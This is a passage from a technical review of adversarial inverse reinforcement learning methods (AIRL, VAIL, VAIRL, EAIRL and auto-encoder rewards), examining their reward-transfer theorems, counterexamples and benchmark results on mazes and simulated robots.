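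A chessboard shows what goes wrong without this. Suppose a counter must move to an adjacent square at every step, up, down or sideways. Each move changes the square's colour, so no white square is ever linked to a black one. Any reward on the squares can then be altered by subtracting 10 from every white square and, with γ = 0.9, adding 9 to every black square. Because the colours always alternate, the discounted changes total −10 + 8.1 − 8.1 + … = −10 along every path from a white start and 0 along every path from a black start. They affect no decision, so no demonstration can reveal them. But if a new environment lets the counter stay put, the altered reward strongly favours staying on a black square.

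If the expert could have stayed in place during training, its willingness to do so on white squares would have exposed the error. Fu and colleagues note that adding an action that lets the agent stay in place makes an environment decomposable, provided every state can eventually be reached from every other.

Their Theorem 5.1 concerns any inverse reinforcement learning method. Suppose the true reward r(s) is state-only, the dynamics are decomposable, and the method finds a state-only reward r'(s) with the same optimal policy. Then r' is disentangled for all dynamics. The proof goes as follows:

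1. If two rewards have the same soft-optimal policy, their Q-values differ only by a function of the state, so Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − u(s) for some u.
2. Substituting this into the recursion for Q gives r'(s) = r(s) + γE[u(s')] − u(s).
3. Nothing else in that equation depends on the action, so E[u(s')] must be the same for every action. The paper concludes that u is equal at all the states that s can lead to.
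4. Links spread this equality to every state, so u is constant and r' = r + a constant.

The leftover constant doesn't affect which policy is best when every episode has the same length, but when an episode can end early, a constant can change whether ending it increases the agent's total reward. In Hopper, for example, a fixed positive reward at each step encourages the agent to stay upright so that the episode continues.

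A second result, Theorem C.1, applies to AIRL itself and also assumes that transitions are deterministic and that training reaches the optimal f. The advantage is then r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), which has the same form as g(s) + γh(s') − h(s). Because the two are equal on every transition, decomposability implies that their matching terms are equal up to constants. Kang derives h = V + c and g = r + (1 − γ)c. With γ = 0.99, an offset of 10 in h changes g by only 0.1.

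Theorem 5.2 states the converse, that a reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only. The proof uses a three-state version of the exit swap, in which an agent moves back and forth between S and either A, which has reward 1, or B, which has reward −1. An equivalent reward can instead be given at S for the action that leads to A. If the actions then swap destinations, an agent trained on that reward keeps going to B. A more general argument against action-dependent rewards uses an environment where every action in a state leads to the same place. A state-only reward gives no reason to prefer one action there, so any reward that differs between the actions produces a different policy.

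The theorem as stated is too broad, because it also covers rewards that depend on the next state. The reward r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) depends on s', yet Ng, Harada and Russell's shaping theorem guarantees that it has the same optimal policy as r under any dynamics. So AIRL's full score f, evaluated on the new environment's transitions, has the same optimal policy as g. The reward therefore transfers because g does not depend on the action, not because h is discarded.

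### Transfer tests

Fu and colleagues first tested the method on random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. Only actions taken in state 0 earned a reward, which was always 1. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when g depended only on the state, but recovered a shaped advantage when g also depended on the action. They then drew a new transition matrix and trained new policies on the learned rewards, which were held fixed. Policies trained on the state-only reward performed optimally, while those trained on the state–action reward did only slightly better than acting at random.

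In the next test, a wall in a maze was moved so that a point mass that had gone around it on the left during training had to go around it on the right at test time. State-only AIRL was the only method that reached the goal consistently. The state–action rewards encouraged the agent to follow its old path, which the wall now blocked. GAN-GCL, the whole-trajectory method, scored −40.2 with a state–action reward and −41.8 with a state-only one. A GAIL policy copied directly into the new maze scored −29.9. When *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reran the task, state-only AIRL scored −8.87 ± 0.79.

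In the hardest test, the researchers changed the agent's body. A four-legged robot, the ant, learned to run forwards, and the researchers then disabled and shrank its two front legs. The original ant ran with its body sideways, but the modified ant had to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, so copying the old gait would not work.

| Method | Score on the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| GAIL, policy copied across | −58.8 |
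| GAN-GCL, state–action reward | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| TRPO trained on the true reward | 315.5 |

Of these methods, only state-only AIRL learned a reward that made the ant crawl forwards. But its score was 41% of that achieved with the true reward, so the paper's description of the transferred behaviour as "optimal or near-optimal" fits the ant poorly. The GAN-GCL results also provide little evidence about transfer, since that method had already failed to learn the original task. On the robot tasks, AIRL's g was also linear, while GAN-GCL used a two-layer network. A simpler reward is less able to memorise a gait, so the state-only restriction may not fully explain AIRL's better results.

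Later reruns gave mixed results. *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* got 111.71 ± 18.35 for state-only AIRL on the disabled ant, close to the original figure. Its own variant, which adds a learned weight for each state, reached 298.09 ± 42.18. Since this other state-only reward did far better, much of the shortfall seems to come from how AIRL fits the reward. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained AIRL with reused experience and could not relearn the task on the disabled ant. The paper suggests that the leg proportions Fu and colleagues chose may have made relearning easier.

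Some experiments with altered ants test whether the policy transfers, rather than the reward. *oIRL* (2020) ran AIRL's trained policy on new bodies without training a new one on the learned reward. The policy scored 134.3 on an ant with one shortened leg, compared with 335.4 from training on the true reward, and −11.6 on an ant with doubled legs, compared with 142.9. A reused policy can thus earn 40% of the full score when the change to the body is mild. A good transfer score is therefore evidence for the reward only where the reused policy fails, as it did in Fu and colleagues' test.

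### Random transitions

Step 3 in the proof of Theorem 5.1 does not hold when transitions are random, because equal averages of u do not imply that u is equal at every possible next state.

For example, suppose that from S an agent can stay in S, take action A to reach X, or take action B, which leads to Y or Z with equal probability. X, Y and Z all lead back to S. Since S can reach all four states in one step, the dynamics are decomposable. Adding 1 to any state-only reward in Z and subtracting 1 in Y doesn't change the optimal policy, because the two changes cancel on average for an agent that takes B. If the dynamics then change so that B always leads to Z, the altered reward makes B look better than it is. The altered reward is state-only and gives the right policy in a decomposable environment, but it is not disentangled. This contradicts Theorem 5.1 as stated.

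Kang identifies the missing assumption, which he calls a completeness condition. It says that if, in each state, the expected value of a function u at the next state is the same for every action, then u must be constant. The coin toss violates this condition. The 16-state environments of Fu and colleagues probably satisfied it, which would explain why AIRL recovered the reward there. With four actions, four expected values must be equal in each state, which gives three equations per state. Sixteen states give 48 equations for the 16 unknown values of u, and when the transition probabilities are drawn at random, constant functions are almost always the only solutions.

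Random transitions cause a second problem, because AIRL's score may not be able to equal the advantage. The target log π_E(B|S) is a single number, but g(S) + γh(s') − h(S) takes different values after Y and after Z unless h(Y) = h(Z). Fu and colleagues treat f as an estimate of the advantage from a single sample of the next state. Kang objects that exact recovery then fails before the question of splitting the score arises. He discusses a 2024 variant that replaces h(s') with its expected value under a learned model of the dynamics. This lets f equal the advantage, up to errors in the model, but reward recovery still needs completeness.

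### The rank condition

Two papers from 2024 defend AIRL by replacing decomposability with a condition from linear algebra. Both use the matrix P, whose entries are the probabilities of moving from one state to another when the agent follows the expert's policy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that as γ approaches 1, AIRL recovers a transferable reward if

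rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

where I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. In words, the only functions of state whose expected next value always equals their current value are constants. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, go further and call the condition both necessary and sufficient.

Their derivation starts from step 2 of the proof above and averages it over the expert's actions. With b = r' − r, this gives b = γPu − u. They then argue that the rank condition makes u constant, and therefore that b is constant too.

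That conclusion does not follow. The proof of Theorem 5.1 requires the equation to hold for every action separately. Averaging leaves only one equation per state, and for any u, some b satisfies it. The chessboard is a counterexample. An entropy-regularised expert gives every move a nonzero probability, so the counter can eventually reach any square from any other. The rank condition therefore holds, but the penalty on white squares and the bonus on black ones still cannot be detected.

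Zhang, Liu and colleagues support their condition with a three-state example:

| From | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| State 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| State 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The environment is decomposable because state 2 can reach every state, but P − I has rank 1 instead of 2. They conclude that AIRL cannot recover the reward here. Whether AIRL can recover it depends on why state 2 leads to each state with probability 1/3. If state 2 has three actions, each with a deterministic outcome, then u must be equal at all three states and the reward is determined up to a constant. If state 2 has a single action with a random outcome, the expert has no choices and the demonstrations contain no information about the reward. P is the same in both cases, so no condition on P alone can determine whether the reward is recoverable.

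The second paper examines how often the rank condition holds when P is unknown. It draws each row of P from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which treats all possible sets of next-state probabilities as equally likely. It then uses random matrix theory to show that one singular value of P − I is exactly 0, while with high probability the others lie within roughly |S|^(−1/4) of 1, or about 0.14 for 2,500 states. Because none of the others is near zero, the condition holds by a wide margin. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agreed.

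However, a flat Dirichlet row gives the agent some chance of jumping from any state to any other. A point mass in a maze can move only to nearby positions, so almost every entry in its rows is zero. The paper extends the analysis to environments with a few obstacles, but in its simulations the singular values moved away from 1 as the barriers widened. Kang takes the opposite view of how common suitable environments are, writing that deterministic systems with little branching "routinely fail" decomposability. The two views concern different conditions and different environments, but Kang's condition is the one that determines the reward in the deterministic case.

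### Which algorithm trains the policy

Both 2024 papers conclude that most environments are suitable, and attribute poor transfer to the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL. They compare proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's experience, with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience and adds an entropy bonus.

The experiments tested five transfers with five random seeds each: three between mazes, one to the disabled ant and one to an ant with doubled legs. Rewards that AIRL had learned with PPO transferred well, particularly when SAC then trained the new policy. Policies trained this way performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward in all five transfers. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. Yet SAC had learned faster than PPO in four imitation tasks and reached nearly expert performance, so better imitation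 did not mean a more transferable reward.

The two papers explain this result differently, although they share two authors. Zhang, Liu and colleagues blame SAC's entropy bonus. They derive a version of step 2 for SAC that contains an additional term,

γα E[log π(a'|s')]

where α is the weight of the bonus and a' is the next action. The term depends on the policy, and the policy depends on the dynamics, so the reward would not be disentangled. They contrast this with Theorem 5.1, which they read as using the ordinary recursion for Q, without entropy.

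But Fu and colleagues' proof uses the soft recursion throughout. The additional term appears in the 2024 derivation because the learner has an entropy bonus and the expert has none. If both have the same bonus, the term cancels. PPO does not avoid entropy either, because AIRL's reward for the policy, f − log π, already includes an entropy bonus. SAC adds a second one, which could still do harm. When the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, AIRL's reward is zero, but SAC's bonus still pushes the policy towards random behaviour, so the policy cannot converge exactly to the expert's.

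*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that learning from old experience makes the reward unstable. To learn from actions that an earlier policy chose, an algorithm can weight each one by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. The paper shows that these ratios add variance to the updates, and it attributes the instability to this variance. However, SAC's standard update does not use these ratios, so the calculation does not directly describe the algorithm in the experiments.

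SAC and PPO differ in both respects, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right. Testing an algorithm that reuses experience without an entropy bonus would help. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried one, TD3, but its gradients vanished during imitation. The finding that PPO is the better choice for learning the reward in these tasks doesn't depend on either explanation.

### When training stops short

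All the recovery results assume that the policy matches the expert exactly and that the discriminator is optimal. Until training reaches that point, f also contains a bonus for states that the expert visits more often than the policy does. Making g state-only does not remove this bonus, because the bonus itself depends only on the state. Freezing the reward too early transfers the bonus to the new environment.

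This matters more in some experiments than in others. Zhang, Liu and colleagues transferred rewards from six points late in training (between 4 and 5 million steps for the maze and between 9 and 10 million for the ant), and all of them worked well. By contrast, *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) found AIRL's training unstable and so left it out of its table of robot results.

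Kang points out that when AIRL converges perfectly, f is just the log of the expert's action probabilities, which an analyst could estimate by recording how often the expert chooses each action in each state. Any further information about the reward comes from the state-only restriction and the structure of the transitions.

### Anchor actions

The state-only restriction excludes many plausible rewards, such as one that penalizes the agent for effort, but removing it again allows any choice of h. Econometricians avoid this dilemma by using an anchor action, one action in each state whose reward they already know. In a well-known model of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, whose cost is part of the model's specification.

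Economists need transferable rewards for much the same reason as roboticists. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had some of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied little, so the study's researchers could not use past data to measure directly how people would respond to a cut. They instead estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and simulated their behaviour under others.

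If the anchor action a₀ pays 0 in every state, the soft recursion gives

V(s) = γE[V(s')|s,a₀] − log π_E(a₀|s)

The expert's action probabilities and the dynamics determine everything here except V, and the equation has exactly one bounded solution. The reward of any other action follows from

r(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')|s,a]

Suppose an expert chooses action A 80% of the time and action B 20%, in a single state that both actions return to. If B is the anchor, with a reward of 0, and γ = 0.9, then V = 0.9V + 1.61, so V = 16.1. A's reward is then −0.22 + 16.1 − 14.5 ≈ 1.39, which is log 4, as expected when the expert chooses A four times as often as B.

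With an anchor, the reward may depend on the action, transitions may be random, and the states need not be linked. But the analyst must know the anchor's reward and either know the transition probabilities or estimate them from data. AIRL needs neither, since it learns by acting in the environment. Kang adds that the two approaches can be combined in a deterministic environment, where AIRL can supply the advantage and an anchor can then turn it into a reward.

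Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. This is true in the original environment, where any anchor values fit the demonstrations equally well, but transfer requires the correct values. In the exit example, suppose an analyst sets the reward to 0 for going right and for the only action available in G and in D. The value for G should be 1. The calculation then assigns a reward of 0.9 to going left and 0 to every other action. After the exits swap, an agent trained on this reward goes left into the dead end.

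## Variational limits on the discriminator and the policy (2018)

The recovery results for AIRL assume an optimal discriminator, but such a discriminator gives the policy almost nothing to learn from while the policy is still far from the expert. *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) addressed this by limiting how much information about each state reaches the discriminator's classifier. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Yip and Boots, 2018) instead changed the policy's training to encourage actions with recognisable effects. Both methods are variational because they bound mutual information, but the first uses an upper bound to reduce it and the second uses a lower bound to increase it.

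### Why perfect classification is a problem

Suppose an expert runs at 2 metres per second and the policy's speeds range from 1.0 to 1.5. A threshold at 1.75 separates them perfectly, so the discriminator can keep lowering its logistic loss by making the boundary steeper. Say its log-odds reach 100(v − 1.75) at speed v. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is then about 10⁻³³ at 1.0 m/s and 10⁻¹¹ at 1.5. Both are effectively zero, so the policy gets no usable signal that 1.5 is better. With gentler log-odds of 4(v − 1.75), the rewards would be 0.05 and 0.31, and the policy would speed up.

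The same problem affects an image generator more directly, because it learns by following the gradient of the discriminator's output. Arjovsky and Bottou showed in 2017 that when real and generated samples don't overlap, the optimal discriminator's gradient is zero almost everywhere.

AIRL's reward does not flatten this way, because it is the log-odds itself (−75 and −25 in the steep case). But its discriminator has a related problem, because steps it already classifies confidently have almost no effect on f, so f stops changing once classification is perfect. Many scores separate the two sets equally well, and the data give no reason to prefer one that rises smoothly towards the expert's behaviour.

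An older remedy adds random noise to the discriminator's inputs until the two sets overlap. But if the sets are far apart, a fixed amount of noise makes little difference, and the right amount is hard to choose.

### The bottleneck

Peng and colleagues add the noise to a learned encoding of the state. A network maps each state s to a Gaussian distribution p(z|s), with mean μ(s) and a separate variance for each dimension. The classifier receives only a sample z from this distribution, the bottleneck code. The discriminator must keep the average divergence of these codes from a standard Gaussian within a limit I_c:

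E[KL(p(z|s) ‖ N(0, I))] ≤ I_c

The average is over an equal mixture of expert and policy states. The code then carries at most I_c nats of information about the state, by the upper bound on mutual information.

For one dimension of the code, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). Suppose the encoder maps every expert state to a mean of +1 and every policy state to a mean of −1, both with σ = 1. The divergence is then 0.5 nats for each code, which is the limit that Peng and colleagues used for motion imitation. The two distributions overlap, so the best possible classifier of the codes is right only 84% of the time, and its log-odds, 2z, rise gently with the code z.

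The policy's reward is −log(1 − D), with D evaluated at the mean code, without the noise. In the example, a policy state with a mean code of −1 gets a reward of 0.13, and one with a mean code of 0, halfway to the expert's, gets 0.69. The reward is therefore higher for policy states that are closer to the expert's.

A multiplier β enforces the limit. The discriminator minimises its classification loss plus β times the amount by which the average divergence exceeds I_c. After each gradient step on the encoder and classifier, β changes too:

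β ← max(0, β + α(average KL − I_c))

where α is a small step size, 10⁻⁵ in the motion experiments. If the codes carry too much information, β rises and the penalty gets heavier. If they are within the limit, β falls, possibly to zero. Peng and colleagues also tried fixed values of β. Small ones gave the same performance as GAIL, and large ones sped up early learning but led to a worse final policy. The adaptive version did best.

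They recommend a limit below 1 because separating two equally common classes without error takes one bit. But the divergence in their formulas is in nats, and one bit is 0.69 nats, so a limit of 0.8 would not rule out perfect classification. The limits in their experiments, from 0.05 to 0.5, are low enough to rule it out.

The paper also proves that the bottleneck keeps the generator's gradient from vanishing, because the limit stops codes from moving far apart. With σ = 1 and a limit of 0.5, every mean lies within 1 of the origin, so two means are at most 2 apart, and at that distance the density of a code is still 14% of its peak. However, the proof requires every state to obey the limit, while training enforces it only on average, so a few rare states can still have distant codes. The theorem also applies to a generator that receives the discriminator's gradient directly. A policy receives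 only a reward for each step, so the evidence for imitation has to come from experiments.

### Imitating motion capture

Variational adversarial imitation learning (VAIL) is GAIL with this bottleneck. Peng and colleagues tested it on a simulated humanoid with 34 degrees of freedom, which had to reproduce an acrobatic or everyday movement from a single motion-capture clip. The discriminator compared states only, since motion capture doesn't record actions. The scores are average errors in joint rotation, in radians, over three runs.

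| | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 ± 0.15 | 0.84 ± 0.05 | 1.31 ± 0.16 | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 1.07 ± 0.03 |
| GAIL, noise on inputs | 0.42 ± 0.02 | 0.92 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.08 | 0.21 ± 0.05 | 0.95 ± 0.14 |
| GAIL, gradient penalty | 0.62 ± 0.09 | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 0.80 ± 0.32 | 0.12 ± 0.02 | 0.64 ± 0.04 |
| VAIL | 0.36 ± 0.13 | 0.40 ± 0.08 | 0.40 ± 0.21 | 0.13 ± 0.01 | 0.34 ± 0.05 |
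| VAIL, gradient penalty | 0.46 ± 0.17 | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 0.15 ± 0.01 | 0.10 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.02 |
| Hand-written reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The gradient penalty is another way to smooth the discriminator. It adds the squared slope of D at the expert's states to the loss.

VAIL halves GAIL's error on the backflip, from 42 degrees to 21. Simple input noise does nearly as well there, and the difference is smaller than VAIL's spread across runs. The case for the bottleneck is stronger on the cartwheel and the spin kick, where VAIL's error is little more than half that of the best GAIL variant in the table. The bottleneck makes no difference on running. Falls may explain part of the gap on the hard skills, because the measure assigns the maximum error of π radians to the rest of an episode once the torso touches the ground.

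The discriminator's architecture mattered at least as much as the bottleneck. The GAIL discriminator in the table already uses a network whose weights change with the phase of the movement, so it can score the take-off and the landing of a flip differently. With a more conventional architecture from earlier work, the backflip error was 1.33. Changing the architecture reduced the error by 0.59, and adding the bottleneck reduced it by another 0.38.

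Measurements of the discriminator support the proposed explanation. On the dance, GAIL's discriminator soon classified samples almost perfectly, even with noise added to its inputs. A noisy encoder without the limit only delayed this, because the network can spread its codes far enough apart that the noise no longer matters. With the limit, accuracy settled at about 80%.

Peng and colleagues also trained a simpler two-dimensional figure to run from video frames of 64 × 64 pixels. The figure learned to run with VAIL, but not with GAIL or a reward based on pixel differences. The video was rendered from a simulated figure, which is much easier to learn from than footage of a real person.

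*Intrinsic Reward Driven Imitation Learning via Generative Model* (2020), which proposes a rival method, later compared VAIL with GAIL on Atari games. On Beam Rider, VAIL scored 2,864 with a limit of 0.2 and 2,503 with a limit of 0.5, while the better of two GAIL variants scored 286. On Breakout, VAIL beat GAIL by 36 to 2.5, but the demonstrations averaged 305. The bottleneck improved adversarial imitation on both games but did not make it reliable. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) still uses VAIL's reward as one of three components, and rates it highest of the three for imitation and lowest for stability.

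### A bottleneck inside AIRL

Variational adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (VAIRL) puts the bottleneck inside AIRL's score. One encoder produces a code z_g for the reward term and another produces codes z_h and z_h' for the shaping term, from the current and next states:

f = g(z_g) + γh(z_h') − h(z_h)

The rest of AIRL's discriminator stays the same, and a single limit applies to the divergence of all three codes. The encoder for z_g takes only the current state as input, so g remains a state-only reward.

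The argument about one bit does not apply to VAIRL, because its discriminator also receives π(a|s), which doesn't pass through the bottleneck. If the expert takes an action that the policy gives a one-in-a-million probability, D will be close to 1 unless f is extremely low. The bottleneck makes f smoother but does not strictly limit the discriminator's accuracy. If the code carries too little information, f also cannot equal the expert's advantage, as AIRL's recovery theorem requires.

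Peng and colleagues ran the experiments in the C-maze from Fu and colleagues, which has one internal wall, and in a larger S-maze with two. They learned a reward in each maze, froze it and used it to train a new policy in the maze's mirror image. The scores are returns under the true reward, averaged over five runs.

| | Mirrored S-maze | Mirrored C-maze |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 153.2 | −5.1 |
| VAIRL, gradient penalty | 156.5 ± 5.6 | −9.18 ± 0.4 |
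| VAIRL | 74.0 ± 38.7 | −10.0 ± 2.2 |
| VAIRL, KL limit off (β = 0) | 62.3 ± 33.2 | −25.5 ± 7.2 |
| AIRL, gradient penalty | −0.14 ± 0.3 | −9.14 ± 0.4 |
| AIRL | −0.2 ± 0.1 | −15.3 ± 7.8 |
| VAIL | 20.8 ± 39.7 | −65.6 ± 18.9 |
| GAIL | 1.0 ± 1.3 | −24.6 ± 7.2 |

The KL limit clearly helps VAIRL on the C-maze. Without the limit, VAIRL scores worse than plain AIRL. But AIRL with a gradient penalty does as well as VAIRL with one, so the bottleneck adds no benefit there over the simpler method.

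The S-maze is the better case for VAIRL, since AIRL fails there with or without the penalty. But the S-maze results don't support Peng and colleagues' view that the limit itself matters, and not just the noise from sampling codes. They take the drop in score when the limit is switched off as a sign of this, but on the S-maze the drop is 12 points, with a standard error of about 23 from five runs on each side. Most of VAIRL's advantage over AIRL on this maze remains with the limit off, so it must come from the encoder or its noise.

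Only VAIRL with a gradient penalty solves the S-maze reliably. The table has no row for the penalty without the limit, so it doesn't show whether the limit contributes to that success. The researchers also chose the limit (0.5 for the C-maze and 0.05 for the S-maze) and the penalty weight separately for each maze.

The S-maze scores are also inconsistent with the true reward the paper gives, which is the negative distance to the goal minus a small penalty for large actions. No return under that reward can be positive, yet the expert scores 153.2. The S-maze presumably used a different reward, so its scores are meaningful only relative to the expert's.

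### Simpler ways to restrain the discriminator

A gradient penalty was enough on the C-maze, so some of the bottleneck's benefit may come from regularising the discriminator in any way. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten control tasks while varying some 50 design choices, including seven ways to regularise the discriminator. Regularisation mattered only on the harder tasks, from Humanoid upwards. Spectral normalisation, which rescales a network's weights to limit how sharply its output can change, did best overall. Dropout and weight decay, which are standard in supervised learning, often did as well as methods designed for adversarial training.

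Orsini and colleagues also found that the best learning rate for the discriminator can be 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. A slower discriminator is less likely to get far ahead of the policy. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) reports that spectral normalisation seemed to improve stability, but did not test this rigorously.

In Peng and colleagues' image experiments, combining the bottleneck with a gradient penalty gave the best results on one standard dataset, but training tended to diverge when the bottleneck was combined with spectral normalisation.

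### Empowerment

Qureshi, Yip and Boots argue that a policy trained only to match the demonstrations settles into a narrow set of behaviours, so the discriminator learns a reward that is valid only near those behaviours. They also wanted rewards that depend on actions, because many real tasks penalise effort. Their method, empowerment-regularised AIRL (EAIRL), addresses both issues with empowerment, a quantity from research on intrinsic motivation.

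The empowerment of a state is the most information an agent's action can carry about the next state:

Φ(s) = max over w of I(a; s' | s)

where w(a|s) can be any distribution over actions. At a junction where four actions lead to four different corridors, empowerment is log 4, or 1.39. If two of the actions lead to the same corridor, it is log 3. In a cell where every action leaves the agent in place, it is zero.

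Computing this maximum exactly is infeasible in large problems, so EAIRL uses the variational lower bound, with the action in the role that a latent context would play:

I(a; s' | s) ≥ H(w) + E[log q(a|s,s')]

Here q is an inverse model, a network that predicts which action led from s to s'. For a fixed q, the best w is proportional to exp(E[log q(a|s,s')]), and Φ(s) is the log of its normalising constant. This means that log w(a|s) + Φ(s) should equal the average of log q(a|s,s'). Qureshi and colleagues put the policy in place of w and turned the equation into a loss:

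l_I = (log q(a|s,s') − log π(a|s) − Φ(s))²

They tried the absolute error as well, with similar results. In the discriminator, Φ takes the place of AIRL's free shaping term h, and the reward may depend on the action:

f = r(s,a) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Four networks train at once:

| Network | What it learns to do | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse model q | Predict the action between two successive states | Policy |
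| Potential Φ | Reduce l_I | Policy |
| Reward r | Separate expert steps from policy steps, as part of the discriminator | Expert and policy |
| Policy π | Earn the discriminator's reward and reduce l_I | Policy |

Each round collects new trajectories and then updates the networks in the order shown in the table. For stability, the discriminator computes γΦ(s') with an older copy of Φ, which the algorithm refreshes every few rounds. Only the reward network trains on demonstrations, whereas in AIRL the shaping term also learns from them.

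The policy maximises the usual f − log π minus λ_I times l_I. (The paper's formula adds the loss to an objective that the policy maximises, but the text says that the policy should minimise it.)

### What the extra loss does

The policy is meant to seek states where it has a lot of influence. However, the Φ that minimizes the squared loss is only the average of log q − log π over the policy's own actions. This average is the information bound for the current policy rather than the maximum over all w, so Φ equals empowerment only if the policy already mixes its actions in the most informative way.

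A small policy update that reduces l_I on the policy's own samples is on average the same as one that increases H(π) + E[log q]. Where every action has a recognisable effect, log q is 0 and only the entropy remains, so l_I is a second entropy bonus. It makes the policy try a wider range of actions in the states it visits, but does not steer it towards states with a high Φ.

The paper's appendix argues that the policy maximises empowerment. It treats the absolute error as a negative reward, so that −Φ(s) cancels and leaves γΦ(s') as a bonus for reaching empowered states. The cancellation requires log q > log π + Φ. Training Φ on the absolute error puts it at the median of log q − log π, so this condition should fail on about half of the steps, where −Φ(s) doubles instead. Without the cancellation, Φ enters the reward mainly as ordinary shaping, which doesn't change the optimal policy.

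### Can an action-dependent reward transfer?

Qureshi and colleagues repeated two of Fu and colleagues' transfer tests, the maze with a moved wall and the ant with two disabled legs. The scores are means over five runs.

| | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.07 ± 0.50 | 175.51 ± 27.31 |
| AIRL, state–action reward | −19.28 ± 2.03 | 46.12 ± 14.37 |
| EAIRL, state–action reward | −7.01 ± 0.61 | 348.43 ± 43.17 |
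| Expert | −4.98 ± 0.29 | 432.66 ± 14.38 |

On the ant, EAIRL reaches 81% of the expert's score, compared with 41% for state-only AIRL. In the maze, EAIRL is slightly ahead of state-only AIRL. State–action AIRL learns the same kind of reward as EAIRL, but its reward doesn't transfer, which makes this comparison the most surprising.

According to a theorem by Fu and colleagues, when a task's true reward is state-only, a learned reward must also be state-only to transfer to all dynamics. This does not rule out EAIRL's results, because the ant's true reward penalises large torques. That reward transfers even though it depends on the action, and a state-only reward can't reproduce it. Qureshi and colleagues report that ants trained on AIRL's state-only reward moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over. A reward can also fail under some changes to the dynamics and still work under the two in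 the table.

It is unclear how EAIRL could separate an action's immediate reward from its consequences. In a deterministic environment, a state–action reward can compensate for any shaping term, so at the optimum EAIRL learns log π_E(a|s) − γΦ(s') + Φ(s). This equals the true reward, up to a constant, only if Φ differs from the expert's value function by a constant. But Φ represents empowerment, which has no general connection to the expert's goals. In the earlier example of two exits, the goal and the dead end each offer a single action, so Φ is 0 in both. The learned reward is then 0.9 higher for going left than for going right, and zero for being at the goal. If someone swaps the exits, a new agent trained on this reward walks into the dead end, as it would with AIRL's state–action reward.

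For the ant, Φ may happen to resemble the value function, since an upright ant can do more than an ant on its back and is closer to earning further reward. That would not explain the maze, where an agent's influence at a position has little to do with where the goal is. Qureshi and colleagues give a likelier explanation for both, which is that the extra loss broadens the policy's behaviour. The discriminator then trains on a wider range of states and actions, so its reward is less tied to one route or gait.

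If so, state–action AIRL with a stronger entropy bonus might transfer just as well. The paper doesn't test this, or test the new shaping term and the new policy loss separately. The baselines also vary between papers. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, state–action AIRL scored −41.4 on the disabled ant and −31.2 in the maze. The evidence for EAIRL's transfer is a large difference on one robot and a small one in a maze, and it isn't clear which component caused either.

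On plain imitation, EAIRL performs about as well as state–action AIRL. It scores 1,870 on Half-Cheetah, compared with 1,826 for AIRL and 1,880 for GAIL, and is about 100 points behind GAIL on the ordinary ant. But these policies were trained with λ_I = 0.001, while the transfer experiments used 1, so the imitation scores don't show how well the policies learned alongside the transferable rewards performed.

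Yoo and Seo (2022) later used EAIRL as a baseline in *Learning Multi-Task Transferable Rewards via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. EAIRL matched GAIL on Hopper and was better at picking up and placing a block, succeeding 82% of the time compared with GAIL's 46%. On a set of ten manipulation tasks, its success rate fell to 43%. Yoo and Seo raised this to 82% by adding a variable for the current sub-task to the networks and a fifth network to infer it.

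### Auto-encoder rewards

Another response to overconfident discriminators is to replace the classifier with an auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. *Auto-Encoding Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) trains the auto-encoder to reconstruct the expert's steps well and the policy's badly, and sets the reward for each step to 1/(1 + the squared reconstruction error).

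The motivating example is a cart that the expert always moves at a speed of 2. A classifier can confidently reject a speed of 1.9, whereas an auto-encoder that reconstructs it as 2 has a squared error of only 0.01 and gives a reward of 0.99. Adversarial training pushes the auto-encoder to reconstruct 1.9 badly, which lowers this reward, so the method clips the network's weights to limit how sharply the reward can change.

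On six simulated robots, the method averaged 92% of the expert's score, compared with 83% for a GAIL-style discriminator. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues added noise to the demonstrations, it reached 81%, while the best alternative, based on optimal transport, fell to 54%. A variational auto-encoder did slightly worse than an ordinary one in both settings, so the benefit does not come from a variational bound. The reward is always positive, like GAIL's, which may explain some of the advantage on robots whose episodes end when they fall.

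## Training an encoder, a policy and a reward decoder together (2019 onward)

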